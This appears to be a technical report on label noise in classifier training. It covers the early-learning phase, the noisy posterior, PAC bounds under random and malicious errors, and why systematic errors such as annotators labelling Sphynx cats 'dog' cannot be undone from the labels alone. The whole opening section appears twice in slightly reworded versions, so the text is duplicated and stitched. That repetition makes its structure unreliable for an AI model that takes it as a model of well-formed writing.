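# Why early-learning theory fails for systematic and instance-dependent label errors

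## Label errors and the early-learning phase

In machine learning, label noise means wrong labels in training data. A classifier learns from pairs of an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and a label that names its class. The labels usually come from people working quickly or from unchecked web searches, so some are wrong. Neural networks have enough capacity to fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones, but they often fit the right ones first, and for a while they classify many mislabeled examples correctly. Several proofs explain why this happens, but they assume that the errors are random, or at least that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar inputs. Human errors do not always meet these assumptions.

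The *clean label* of an input is its true class. The *noisy label* is its label in the training set, which may be correct. The *noise rate* is the fraction of labels that are wrong, either over the whole training set or within some group of inputs. The choice of group matters a great deal in this report.

### Kinds of error

*Symmetric noise* is the simplest model. With a fixed probability, a label drawn uniformly at random replaces the original, regardless of the input. Suppose a clerk labelling handwritten digits rolls a ten-sided die for 40% of the images and writes down the result. One roll in ten gives the correct label, so the noise rate is 36%. Other researchers draw only from the nine wrong classes, which makes the noise rate 40%. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) distinguishes the two conventions,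 and the difference matters when comparing noise rates across papers.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the chance of an error depends only on the input's true class. For example, a clerk labeling handwritten digits might label a fifth of all 3s as 4s and the rest correctly. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes this model with a matrix whose entry $M_{p,q}$ is the probability that an input of class $p$ gets the label $q$. Symmetric noise is a special case. Because the matrix depends only on class, a neat 3 and a scrawled 3 have the same chance of being mislabeled.

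*Instance-dependent noise* removes that restriction by letting the matrix vary with the input. Chen and colleagues show an 8 that an annotator could easily take for a 6, another that could pass for a 7, and an airplane that resembles a ship. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs get more wrong labels. But the definition also includes errors that don't come from difficulty. It covers an annotator who guesses when a digit is blurred, as well as one who confidently mislabels one kind of input nearly every time.

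That last case is *systematic error*, which is a mistake in the same direction on most inputs of some recognisable kind. The running example comes from *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023). Annotators are good at sorting photographs into cats and dogs, but they have never come across the Sphynx, a hairless breed of cat. People tell cats from dogs partly by their whiskers, and Bai and colleagues note that the Sphynx has none. So the annotators label most of the Sphynx photographs "dog". A second annotator with the same gap in knowledge would not help, because the two would agree.

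Such a mistake barely raises the overall noise rate. Bai and colleagues labelled every airplane on the ground in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, as an automobile. This made every label in that subclass wrong, but only 2.7% of labels overall. They call this *subclass-dominant noise*, meaning that the most common label in at least one subclass is wrong.

### The noisy posterior

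With two classes, + and −, one formula covers all of these models. Let $p(x)$ be the clean probability of +, that is, the probability that an input $x$ truly belongs to +. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that a true positive at $x$ gets the label −, and $b(x)$ the probability that a true negative gets the label +. A training label of + can then come about in two ways. Either the input is positive and its label survived, or it is negative and its label flipped. Adding the two gives

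$$P(\text{noisy label is } + \mid x) = (1-a(x))\,p(x) + b(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

This is the *noisy posterior*, which Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive for arbitrary flip rates. It matters because a well-fitted model of the training labels estimates this quantity. The clean probability $p(x)$ appears nowhere in the data except through it. The noise models differ only in what they allow $a$ and $b$ to be:

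| Noise model | Restriction on the flip rates | Noisy posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $a(x)=b(x)=r$, one constant for all inputs | $r+(1-2r)\,p(x)$ |
| Class-conditional | $a(x)=a$ and $b(x)=b$, two constants | $b+(1-a-b)\,p(x)$ |
| Instance-dependent, equal rates | $a(x)=b(x)=r(x)$ | $r(x)+(1-2r(x))\,p(x)$ |
| Instance-dependent, general | $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ vary freely | $b(x)+(1-a(x)-b(x))\,p(x)$ |

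In the symmetric row, redrawing a label at random flips it only half the time, so $r$ stays below one half unless every label is redrawn. Names for the last two rows vary between papers. Menon and colleagues reserve "instance-dependent" for equal rates and call the general case "instance- and label-dependent", while *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) calls the equal-rate case "purely instance-dependent". Chen and colleagues use "instance-dependent" for the general case, which is what the term means from here on.

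Menon and colleagues also require $a(x)+b(x)<1$ for every input, which ensures that the label carries some information about the truth. If the two rates add up to exactly 1, $p(x)$ drops out of the formula and the label carries no such information.

The condition $a(x)+b(x)<1$ does not guarantee that the noisy posterior favors the true label. Let + stand for cat. A Sphynx is unambiguously a cat, so $p(x)=1$ and the noisy posterior is $1-a(x)$. If annotators flip most Sphynx labels, $a(x)$ exceeds one half and the noisy posterior falls below one half. Suppose the same annotators never mistake a dog for a cat, so that $b(x)=0$. Then $a(x)+b(x)<1$ still holds as long as an occasional Sphynx gets its correct label. A model that fits these training labels well will classify the Sphynx as a dog, and more photographs from the same annotators will make it more confident in that error. The equal-rate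 model excludes this case because there the condition forces each flip rate below one half.

### One step of gradient descent

The noisy posterior describes what a model should predict given unlimited data, but not the order in which a network learns. Determining that order requires looking at the training updates.

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network in small steps, each of which lowers a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions match the labels. In the two-class case the network computes a score $z(x)$ and converts it into a probability $f(x)$ of +. Write the noisy label as $\tilde y = 1$ for + and $\tilde y = 0$ for −. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a step on a single example is

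$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(f(x)-\tilde y\big)\,\nabla_\theta z(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The term in brackets is the *residual*, prediction minus label. The vector $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the score of this particular input; in a linear model it is just the input itself. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write out the same form for deep networks with many classes and point out that the label enters only through the residual. A wrong label therefore leaves the direction alone and changes the sign and size of the push along it.

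Suppose ten photographs of tabby cats are represented by vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and two of them are mislabelled "dog". An untrained network gives each photograph a probability of about one half of being a cat, so the residual is about $-\tfrac12$ for each of the eight correct examples and $+\tfrac12$ for each of the two wrong ones. All ten examples push the network about equally hard, but eight push it towards "cat" and two towards "dog". In this phase, called *early learning*, the network therefore moves towards "cat" for all ten photographs, including the two mislabelled ones.

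Later in training, once $f(x)$ reaches 0.9, the eight correct examples have residuals of only $-0.1$ and the two wrong ones have residuals of $0.9$, so the two outweigh the eight. The pushes along the direction that all ten share cancel at $f(x)=0.8$, which is the noisy posterior for this group. The network can then lower the loss further only by using whatever distinguishes the two mislabelled photographs from the rest, perhaps a sofa in the background. A large network has enough parameters to do this, and it ends up predicting "dog" for those two. This fitting of individual wrong labels is called *memorization*.

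The head start in the example depended on a *correct local majority*, meaning that correct labels outnumbered wrong ones, eight to two, among inputs that the model treats as similar. With more than two classes, random errors have even less effect because they are spread over several wrong classes. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, offers the intuition that inconsistent gradients from noisy examples counteract each other early in training, while the patterns that a class shares add up. If the clerk with the ten-sided die rolls for 80% of the digits, 72% of the labels are wrong, but the true class still gets 28% of the labels and each wrong class gets only 8%.

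### What the experiments of 2017 found

This line of research began when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues studied why large networks generalise, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks without retuning them. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and about 10% on the test set, which is chance level. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, it fitted 95.20% of random labels. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training sets perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the noise rate instead of jumping to chance. The networks had therefore picked up the remaining signal while fitting the noise.

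Those results mostly concern the end of training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tracked accuracy during training. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with random labels on between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy got high, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Over the same period the decision boundaries became far more complex, as measured by how many inputs could be classified differently after a tiny change to their pixels. In a separate experiment, they trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real labels, the network classified many examples correctly every time or incorrectly every time. With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty, but still by more than chance would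 explain. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn shared patterns even from randomly labeled data.

Validation accuracy measures early learning only indirectly. Liu and colleagues tracked the mislabelled examples themselves, training a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to predicting the wrong labels. Language models seem to behave similarly. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work on BERT, an early language model, that found a fitting phase, a settling phase and then memorization when the model was trained on noisy text labels.

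### Why the pattern was attractive, and where it is already shaky

If a network learns the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones, one can stop training in between. *Early stopping* does this by ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, without needing to identify the wrong labels. *Sample selection* keeps for training only the examples that the model fits early or with low loss, on the theory that mislabelled examples have high loss while the network still disagrees with their labels. In co-teaching, a method Liu and colleagues describe, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other. The main alternative was to estimate the matrix of flip rates and correct the loss for it, but Bai and colleagues point out that accurate estimates need assumptions that real data rarely satisfy. Early stopping and sample selection seem attractive by comparison because they don't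 need these estimates.

Even when label errors are random, memorizing them does not always do much damage. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs plus 1,400 automobiles with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles, but larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label. The larger networks' results were qualitatively the same when the random labels went to cats and dogs instead. Early stopping may gain little in such cases. The finding is less relevant to sample selection, which relies on the order in which networks learn examples, not on the harm done by the end of training.

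Networks can also fit noisy labels before clean ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes this in small networks trained on modular arithmetic and on MNIST. Every update there used the full training set, whereas most networks train on small batches, so I would not conclude that the usual pattern isn't real.

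## Label errors and the early-learning phase

Label noise is the machine-learning term for wrong labels in training data. A classifier learns from inputs, such as photographs or sentences, each paired with a label that names its class. The labels usually come from people working quickly or from unchecked web searches, so some are wrong. Neural networks can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones, but they often fit the right ones first. For a while during training, a network gives the correct answer even on many examples whose labels are wrong. Several proofs explain why this happens, but they assume that the errors are random, or at least that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar inputs. People's mistakes do not always meet these conditions.

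The *clean label* of an input is its true class. The *noisy label* is its label in the training set, which may well be correct. The *noise rate* is the fraction of labels that are wrong, either over the whole training set or within some group of inputs, and the choice of group matters a great deal.

### Kinds of error

*Symmetric noise* is the simplest model. With a fixed probability, a label drawn uniformly at random replaces the original, regardless of the input. Suppose a clerk labelling handwritten digits rolls a ten-sided die for 40% of the images and writes down the result. On average, one roll in ten gives the correct digit, so the noise rate is 36%. Other researchers draw only from the nine wrong classes, which makes the noise rate 40%. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) distinguishes the two conventions,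 which matters when comparing noise rates across papers.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the chance of an error depends only on the input's true class. The clerk might label a random fifth of all 3s as 4s and label the rest correctly. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes this model with a matrix whose entry $M_{p,q}$ is the probability that an input of class $p$ gets the label $q$. Symmetric noise is a special case. Because the matrix gives every 3 the same chance of being mislabeled, it cannot represent a clerk who mislabels scrawled 3s more often than neat ones.

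*Instance-dependent noise* lets the matrix vary with the input. Chen and colleagues show an 8 that an annotator could take for a 6, another that could pass for a 7, and an airplane that looks like a ship. According to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs get more wrong labels. The definition covers an annotator who guesses when a digit is blurred, but also one who confidently gets one kind of input wrong nearly every time.

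That last case is *systematic error*, which is a mistake in the same direction on most inputs of some recognisable kind. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) provides the running example. Annotators are sorting photographs into cats and dogs. They are good at it, but they have never come across the Sphynx, a hairless breed of cat. People partly rely on whiskers to tell a cat from a dog, and Bai and colleagues note that the Sphynx has none, so the annotators label most of the Sphynx photographs "dog". Asking a second annotator who also doesn't know the breed would not help, because the two would agree.

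Mislabelling an entire subclass may add little to the overall noise rate. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Bai and colleagues labelled every airplane on the ground as an automobile, which made only 2.7% of all labels wrong. They call this *subclass-dominant noise*, meaning that the most common label in at least one subclass is wrong.

### The noisy posterior

With two classes, + and −, one formula covers all of these models. Let $p(x)$ be the clean probability of +, that is, the probability that an input $x$ truly belongs to +. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that a true positive at $x$ gets the label −, and $b(x)$ the probability that a true negative gets the label +. A training label of + can then come about in two ways. Either the input is positive and its label survived, or it is negative and its label flipped. Adding the two gives

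$$P(\text{noisy label is } + \mid x) = (1-a(x))\,p(x) + b(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

This is the *noisy posterior*, which Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive for flip rates that vary with the input. It matters because a well-fitted model of the training labels estimates this quantity. The clean probability $p(x)$ leaves no trace in the labels except through it. The noise models differ only in what they allow $a$ and $b$ to be:

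| Noise model | Restriction on the flip rates | Noisy posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $a(x)=b(x)=r$, one constant for all inputs | $r+(1-2r)\,p(x)$ |
| Class-conditional | $a(x)=a$ and $b(x)=b$, two constants | $b+(1-a-b)\,p(x)$ |
| Instance-dependent, equal rates | $a(x)=b(x)=r(x)$ | $r(x)+(1-2r(x))\,p(x)$ |
| Instance-dependent, general | $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ vary freely | $b(x)+(1-a(x)-b(x))\,p(x)$ |

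In the symmetric row, redrawing a label at random flips it only half the time, so $r$ stays below one half unless every label is redrawn. Papers use different names for the last two rows. Menon and colleagues reserve "instance-dependent" for equal rates and call the general case "instance- and label-dependent", while *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) calls the equal-rate case "purely instance-dependent". Chen and colleagues and Bai and colleagues use "instance-dependent" for the general model.

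Menon and colleagues also require $a(x)+b(x)<1$ for every input, which ensures that the observed label always carries some information about the true label. If the two rates added up to exactly 1 at some input, $p(x)$ would drop out of the formula and that information would be lost.

This condition does not guarantee that the true class is the more likely noisy label, and the Sphynx is a counterexample. Let + stand for cat. A Sphynx is unambiguously a cat, so $p(x)=1$ and the noisy posterior is $1-a(x)$. Annotators flip most Sphynx labels, so $a(x)$ exceeds one half and the noisy posterior falls below one half. Suppose the same annotators never label a dog as a cat, so that $b(x)=0$. Then $a(x)+b(x)<1$ still holds as long as an occasional Sphynx is labeled correctly. A model that fits the noisy posterior exactly will classify the Sphynx as a dog, and more photographs labeled by the same annotators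 will not change that. The equal-rate model excludes this case because there the condition forces each flip rate below one half.

### One step of gradient descent

The noisy posterior describes what a model should predict given unlimited data, but not the order in which a network learns. Finding that order requires looking at the training updates.

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network in small steps that lower a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions match the labels. In the two-class case the network computes a score $z(x)$ and converts it into a probability $f(x)$ of +. Write the noisy label as $\tilde y = 1$ for + and $\tilde y = 0$ for −. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a step on a single example is

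$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(f(x)-\tilde y\big)\,\nabla_\theta z(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The term in brackets is the *residual*, prediction minus label. The vector $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the score of this particular input; in a linear model it is just the input itself. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write out the same form for deep networks with many classes and point out that label noise affects the gradient only through the residual. A wrong label therefore leaves the direction alone and changes the sign and size of the push along it.

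Suppose a training set contains ten photographs of tabby cats, so alike that their directions nearly coincide, and two are mislabelled "dog". An untrained network gives every input a probability of about one half, so the residual is about $-\tfrac12$ for each of the eight correct examples and $+\tfrac12$ for each of the two wrong ones. The examples push the network with equal strength, eight towards "cat" and two towards "dog". During *early learning*, the network therefore moves towards "cat" for all ten photographs, including the two mislabelled ones.

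As training raises $f(x)$, the residuals of the correct examples shrink and those of the wrong ones grow. At $f(x)=0.9$, the correct examples would have residuals of $-0.1$ and the wrong ones $0.9$, so the two would outweigh the eight. Along the direction that the ten share, the gradients cancel at $f(x)=0.8$, which is the noisy posterior for this group. The network can then lower the loss further only by using features that distinguish the two mislabelled photographs from the rest, perhaps a sofa in the background. A large network has enough parameters to do this, and it eventually predicts "dog" for those two. This fitting of individual wrong labels is called *memorization*.

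The head start in the example depended on a *correct local majority*, meaning that correct labels outnumbered wrong ones, eight to two, among inputs that the model treats as similar. With more than two classes, random errors have even less effect because they are spread across several wrong classes. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, offers the intuition that inconsistent gradients from noisy examples counteract each other early in training, while the patterns that a class shares add up. If the clerk rolls the ten-sided die for 80% of the digits, 72% of the labels are wrong, but among images of any one digit the correct label still makes up 28% and each wrong label only 8%.

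### What the experiments of 2017 found

Experiments on label noise preceded early-learning theory. To investigate why large networks generalise, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks without retuning anything. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and about 10% on the test set, the level of guessing. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger version fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training sets perfectly, but their test error rose gradually towards chance as the noise rate increased, so they had picked up the remaining signal while fitting the noise.

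Those results mostly concern the end of training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied how networks change during training. They gave between 20% and 80% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10 random labels. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy got high, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Over the same period the decision boundaries became far more complex, as measured by how many inputs had a differently classified point within a tiny change of pixels. In a separate experiment, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random initializations. Many examples with real labels were classified correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time, whereas examples with random labels differed much less in difficulty. They still differed more than chance would explain, which Arpit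 and colleagues took as a sign that networks use patterns shared across examples even when the labels are random.

Validation accuracy measures the early-learning phase only indirectly. Liu and colleagues tracked the mislabelled examples themselves while training a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later switched to predicting the wrong labels. Language models seem to behave similarly. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work on BERT, an early language model, that found a fitting phase, a settling phase and then memorization on noisy text labels.

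### Why the pattern was attractive, and where it is already shaky

If a network predicts the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones, one can stop training in between. This method, *early stopping*, ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, and it does not require anyone to know which labels are wrong. *Sample selection* trains only on the examples that the model fits early or with low loss, on the theory that mislabelled examples have high loss while the network's predictions still differ from their labels. In co-teaching, which Liu and colleagues describe, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on. The main alternative was to estimate the matrix of flip rates and correct for it, but Bai and colleagues point out that accurate estimates need assumptions that are hard to satisfy on real data. Early stopping and sample selection seem appealing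 by comparison because they rely on the network's behaviour during training instead.

Even when label errors are random, memorizing them does not always do much damage. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs plus 1,400 automobiles with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label, and the same held qualitatively when the cats and dogs had the random labels instead. Early stopping may gain little in such cases. The result is less of a problem for sample selection, which relies on the order in which networks learn examples, not on the harm memorization eventually does.

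Networks can also begin fitting noisy labels before clean ones, as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes for small networks on modular arithmetic and MNIST. Every update in those experiments used the full training set, whereas most networks train on small batches, so the result probably limits the usual clean-first pattern without overturning it.

Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn patterns shared by many examples, but these patterns may not match the true labels. They did match in their experiments, because random labels have no pattern to share. Baygorrea and Gomes tested an extreme case where they did not match, replacing every MNIST training label with a randomly chosen incorrect one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, because the network learned the one reliable pattern left in the labels,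 which was that an image is never labeled with its true class.

The Sphynx photographs look alike and most of them are labeled "dog", so most of their residuals push the model in the same direction from the first step. Does early learning still work when the errors are consistent?

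## What statistical theory says can be recovered from wrong labels (1988 to 2024)

If a learner had unlimited labelled photographs and computing time, memorization would not be a problem and the order in which a network learns would not matter. Success would depend only on whether the noisy labels determine the true classes. A 1988 proof shows that they do when the errors are random, but they do not in the Sphynx example. This limits every method that works from the noisy labels alone, including early stopping.

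### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a new customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, colleagues search every traveller, so the official finds out who was smuggling. The official then picks one rule from a list of $N$ candidates, one of which is correct. The official succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of travellers. For example, an official who must classify at least 80% of travellers correctly, with 98% confidence, has $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.02$. This criterion, called "probably approximately correct" learning, comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

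If the searches never go wrong, the official can keep any rule that fits all the results, and $\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac N\delta$ searches are enough. One wrong result can break this procedure, because there may then be no rule that fits all the results. Angluin and Laird therefore choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They assume that each label flips independently with the same probability $r<\tfrac12$.

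Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The total is

$$d(1-r)+(1-d)\,r = r+d(1-2r).$$

If each binary label is flipped independently with probability $r$, a rule that is wrong on a fraction $d$ of examples disagrees with an expected fraction $r + d(1-2r)$ of the labels. The correct rule has $d=0$, so it disagrees with a fraction $r$. When $r$ is below one half, noise shrinks the gaps between rules but does not change their order, so the best classifier stays the same.

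Smaller gaps take more data to detect. If the official knows only that the flip rate is at most $r$, then $\frac{2}{\epsilon^2(1-2r)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$ searches are enough. With a thousand candidate rules, that is about 1,600 searches at a flip rate of 20% and 14,400 at 40%, compared with 55 with perfect labels. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even though the labels contain enough information to identify a good rule.

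When the error rate $r$ is $\tfrac12$, the labels are coin flips. Above $\tfrac12$ they become informative again, but Angluin and Laird point out that they are equally good evidence for the opposite rule with the smaller error rate $1-r$. For example, colleagues who get 70% of travellers wrong produce the same records as colleagues who get 30% wrong in a world where the smugglers are innocent and the innocent travellers are smugglers. Angluin and Laird exclude this case by assuming $r<\tfrac12$. This assumption about the colleagues is harmless enough for a customs office, but it can't be confirmed from the records.

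### Malicious errors

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, found it hard to justify assuming that errors are well behaved. They studied a worst case, also due to Valiant. On each draw, with probability $\beta$, an adversary supplies any input with any label it chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the internal state of the learning algorithm.

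The tolerable error rate is much lower when errors are malicious. If the malicious error rate $\beta$ is $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ or more, no algorithm can reach error $\epsilon$, however large the sample. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes this limit as well known. For example, 90% accuracy is achievable when 40% of labels are flipped at random, but not when 9.1% of examples contain malicious errors.

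A small example shows where the number comes from. Suppose two rules disagree about a single input $v$, which makes up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the honest draws. With probability $\beta$, the adversary takes over a draw and supplies $v$ with the wrong label. The sample then contains correct copies of $v$ at rate $(1-\beta)\epsilon$ and wrong copies at rate $\beta$. When $\beta=\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, these rates are equal, so half the copies of $v$ carry each label whichever rule is true, and the two rules generate identical data. A classifier has to give $v$ one label, so its error is $\epsilon$ under one of the rules.

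The adversary succeeds by concentrating its errors on one input, and annotators can do the same without meaning to. They even need fewer errors. If they mislabel half the copies of $v$, that input is equally likely to carry either label, yet only $\epsilon/2$ of all labels are wrong, or 5% where the adversary needed 9.1%. The adversary needs more because chance decides which draws it gets, whereas the annotators' errors all fall on genuine copies of $v$.

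*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) broadly distinguishes "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from "adversarial" noise. Errors made by annotators who have never seen a Sphynx cat fit neither category well, because they affect some photographs more than others but are not meant to mislead anyone.

### When the best noisy classifier is also the best clean one

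*Bounded noise*, also called *Massart noise*, is a compromise between these models. The flip rate $r(x)$ depends on the instance but not on its true class, and the only assumption about it is that it never exceeds some ceiling $r_{\max}$ below one half.

Write $\tilde p(x)$ for the noisy posterior. The best classifier for any set of labels predicts + wherever + has probability above one half. So the best classifier for the noisy labels is also best for the clean ones if $\tilde p(x)$ and $p(x)$ always lie on the same side of one half. Subtracting one half from the general formula for the noisy posterior, and then setting $a(x)=b(x)=r(x)$, gives

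$$\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12=\big(1-a(x)-b(x)\big)\big(p(x)-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(b(x)-a(x)\big),$$

$$\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12=\big(1-2r(x)\big)\big(p(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

Since $1-2r(x)$ is positive under bounded noise, the two sides of the second line have the same sign, which completes the proof. Menon and colleagues prove this result in a slightly different way and extend it to classifiers that are good but not optimal. Choosing the less likely label at $x$ adds $|2p(x)-1|$ to the clean error and $(1-2r(x))|2p(x)-1|$ to the noisy error. A classifier's excess clean error is therefore at most its excess noisy error divided by $1-2r_{\max}$. If the noise rate never exceeds 40%, a classifier within 2 percentage points of the best on noisy labels is within 10 points of the best on clean ones.

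In one experiment, Menon and colleagues took handwritten 6s and 7s, discarded the digits closest to the boundary between the two classes, and flipped some of the remaining labels. Digits nearer the boundary were more likely to have their labels flipped, but always with probability below one half. An algorithm called the Isotron classified 95.7% of the clean test digits correctly with 30% of the labels flipped, and 81% with 45% flipped.

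The guarantee covers plain classification error and little else, because only the threshold of one half stays the same when the flip rate changes. A clinic might instead want to flag every patient whose chance of disease exceeds 10%. The matching threshold on the noisy posterior is 34% if the flip rate at $x$ is 30%, and 10% if the flip rate is zero, so the clinic would have to know the flip rate for each patient.

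The boundary also stays in the same place only when the flip rates are equal. The last term in the first line, $\tfrac12(b(x)-a(x))$, can move an ambiguous input across the boundary even when both rates are low. If an input is truly positive 55% of the time, and annotators miss a fifth of positives but never mislabel a negative, the noisy posterior is 44%. An unambiguous input such as the Sphynx stays on the correct side as long as annotators label it correctly more than half the time.

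Menon and colleagues have a result for unequal error rates. It concerns ranking inputs from least to most likely positive, and it requires, roughly, that errors be most frequent where the true label is most uncertain. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder inputs. The assumption is reasonable for blurred digits, but the Sphynx violates it because annotators mislabel the breed even though it is clearly a cat.

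### Two worlds with the same data

When annotators label most Sphynx photographs "dog", the best classifier for their labels gets the Sphynx wrong. One might still hope that some cleverer method could notice the mistake and undo it. Consider two worlds that are identical except for the following:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True class of a Sphynx | Cat, $p=1$ | Dog, $p=0$ |
| Annotators' error rate on Sphynx photographs | 90% | 10% |
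| Probability of the label "cat" | $(1-0.9)\times 1=0.1$ | $0.1\times 1=0.1$ |

In World A the annotators have a gap in their knowledge. In World B the category "dog" includes the Sphynx, and the annotators are nearly always right.

The same photographs turn up equally often in both worlds, and each photograph has the same chance of each label, so every possible training set is as likely in World A as in World B. A learning algorithm uses only the training set and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so its chance $q$ of classifying a given Sphynx as a cat must also be the same in both. Its error rate on that photograph is $1-q$ in World A and $q$ in World B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the algorithm is wrong at least half the time. This holds for any sample size, type of model, loss or stopping time. If early stopping leads a network to classify the Sphynx as a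 cat in World A, it would do the same in World B, where that classification is wrong.

The example reflects a general problem. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that if annotators' errors are unrestricted, any true class probabilities are compatible with any noisy ones. Its construction uses annotators who ignore the true class and draw labels directly from the noisy distribution. The condition $a(x)+b(x)<1$ rules out these uninformative labels but hardly reduces the ambiguity. Whenever $0<\tilde p(x)<p(x)$, setting $b(x)=0$ and $a(x)=1-\tilde p(x)/p(x)$ reproduces the noisy probabilities and satisfies the condition. A mirror-image choice works when $p(x)<\tilde p(x)<1$. World A is the first case, with $p=1$ and $\tilde p=0.1$.

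We know from zoology, not from the labels, that a Sphynx is a cat, so the labels alone can't rule out World B. A model that groups animals by resemblance may well place the Sphynx with other cats despite its labels, because it has a cat's skull and ears. But the same approach would override the correct label for whales and classify them as fish. Grouping by resemblance relies on an assumption about how categories are defined, and we can't tell from the labels where that assumption holds.

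Outside information makes it possible to tell World A from World B. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) combines a large set of cheaply labelled chest X-rays with a small set that experts have checked. The small set is used to estimate the two flip rates, which determine the correct threshold for the noisy posterior, $\tfrac12(1+b(x)-a(x))$. In World A the threshold for a Sphynx is 0.05, so a noisy posterior of 0.1 means "cat". In World B the threshold is 0.55, so the same posterior means "dog". Later methods differ mainly in where they get this extra information and how much of it they need.

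### Relative signal strength

The two worlds concern one kind of input. To find out how much a whole dataset loses, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues define a score for each input, the *relative signal strength*. Let $p_i(x)$ and $\tilde p_i(x)$ be the clean and noisy probabilities of class $i$. The score is

$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde p_i(x)-\tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x)-p_j(x)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as infinite. The numerator is the lead of the most common noisy label over class $j$, and the denominator is the lead of the most likely true class over $j$. In one of their examples an input certainly belongs to class 2, and the three classes receive 30%, 60% and 10% of its labels. Class 1 is the closest rival, so the score is $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0)=0.3$. If a wrong class receives the most labels, taking that class as $j$ makes the numerator zero, and so the score is zero.

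With two classes, the score is $(\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12)/(p(x)-\tfrac12)$, or zero if that ratio is negative. When both classes flip at the same rate $r(x)$, the score is $1-2r(x)$, the factor that appears in Menon and colleagues' bound. The score is zero for the Sphynx in World A.

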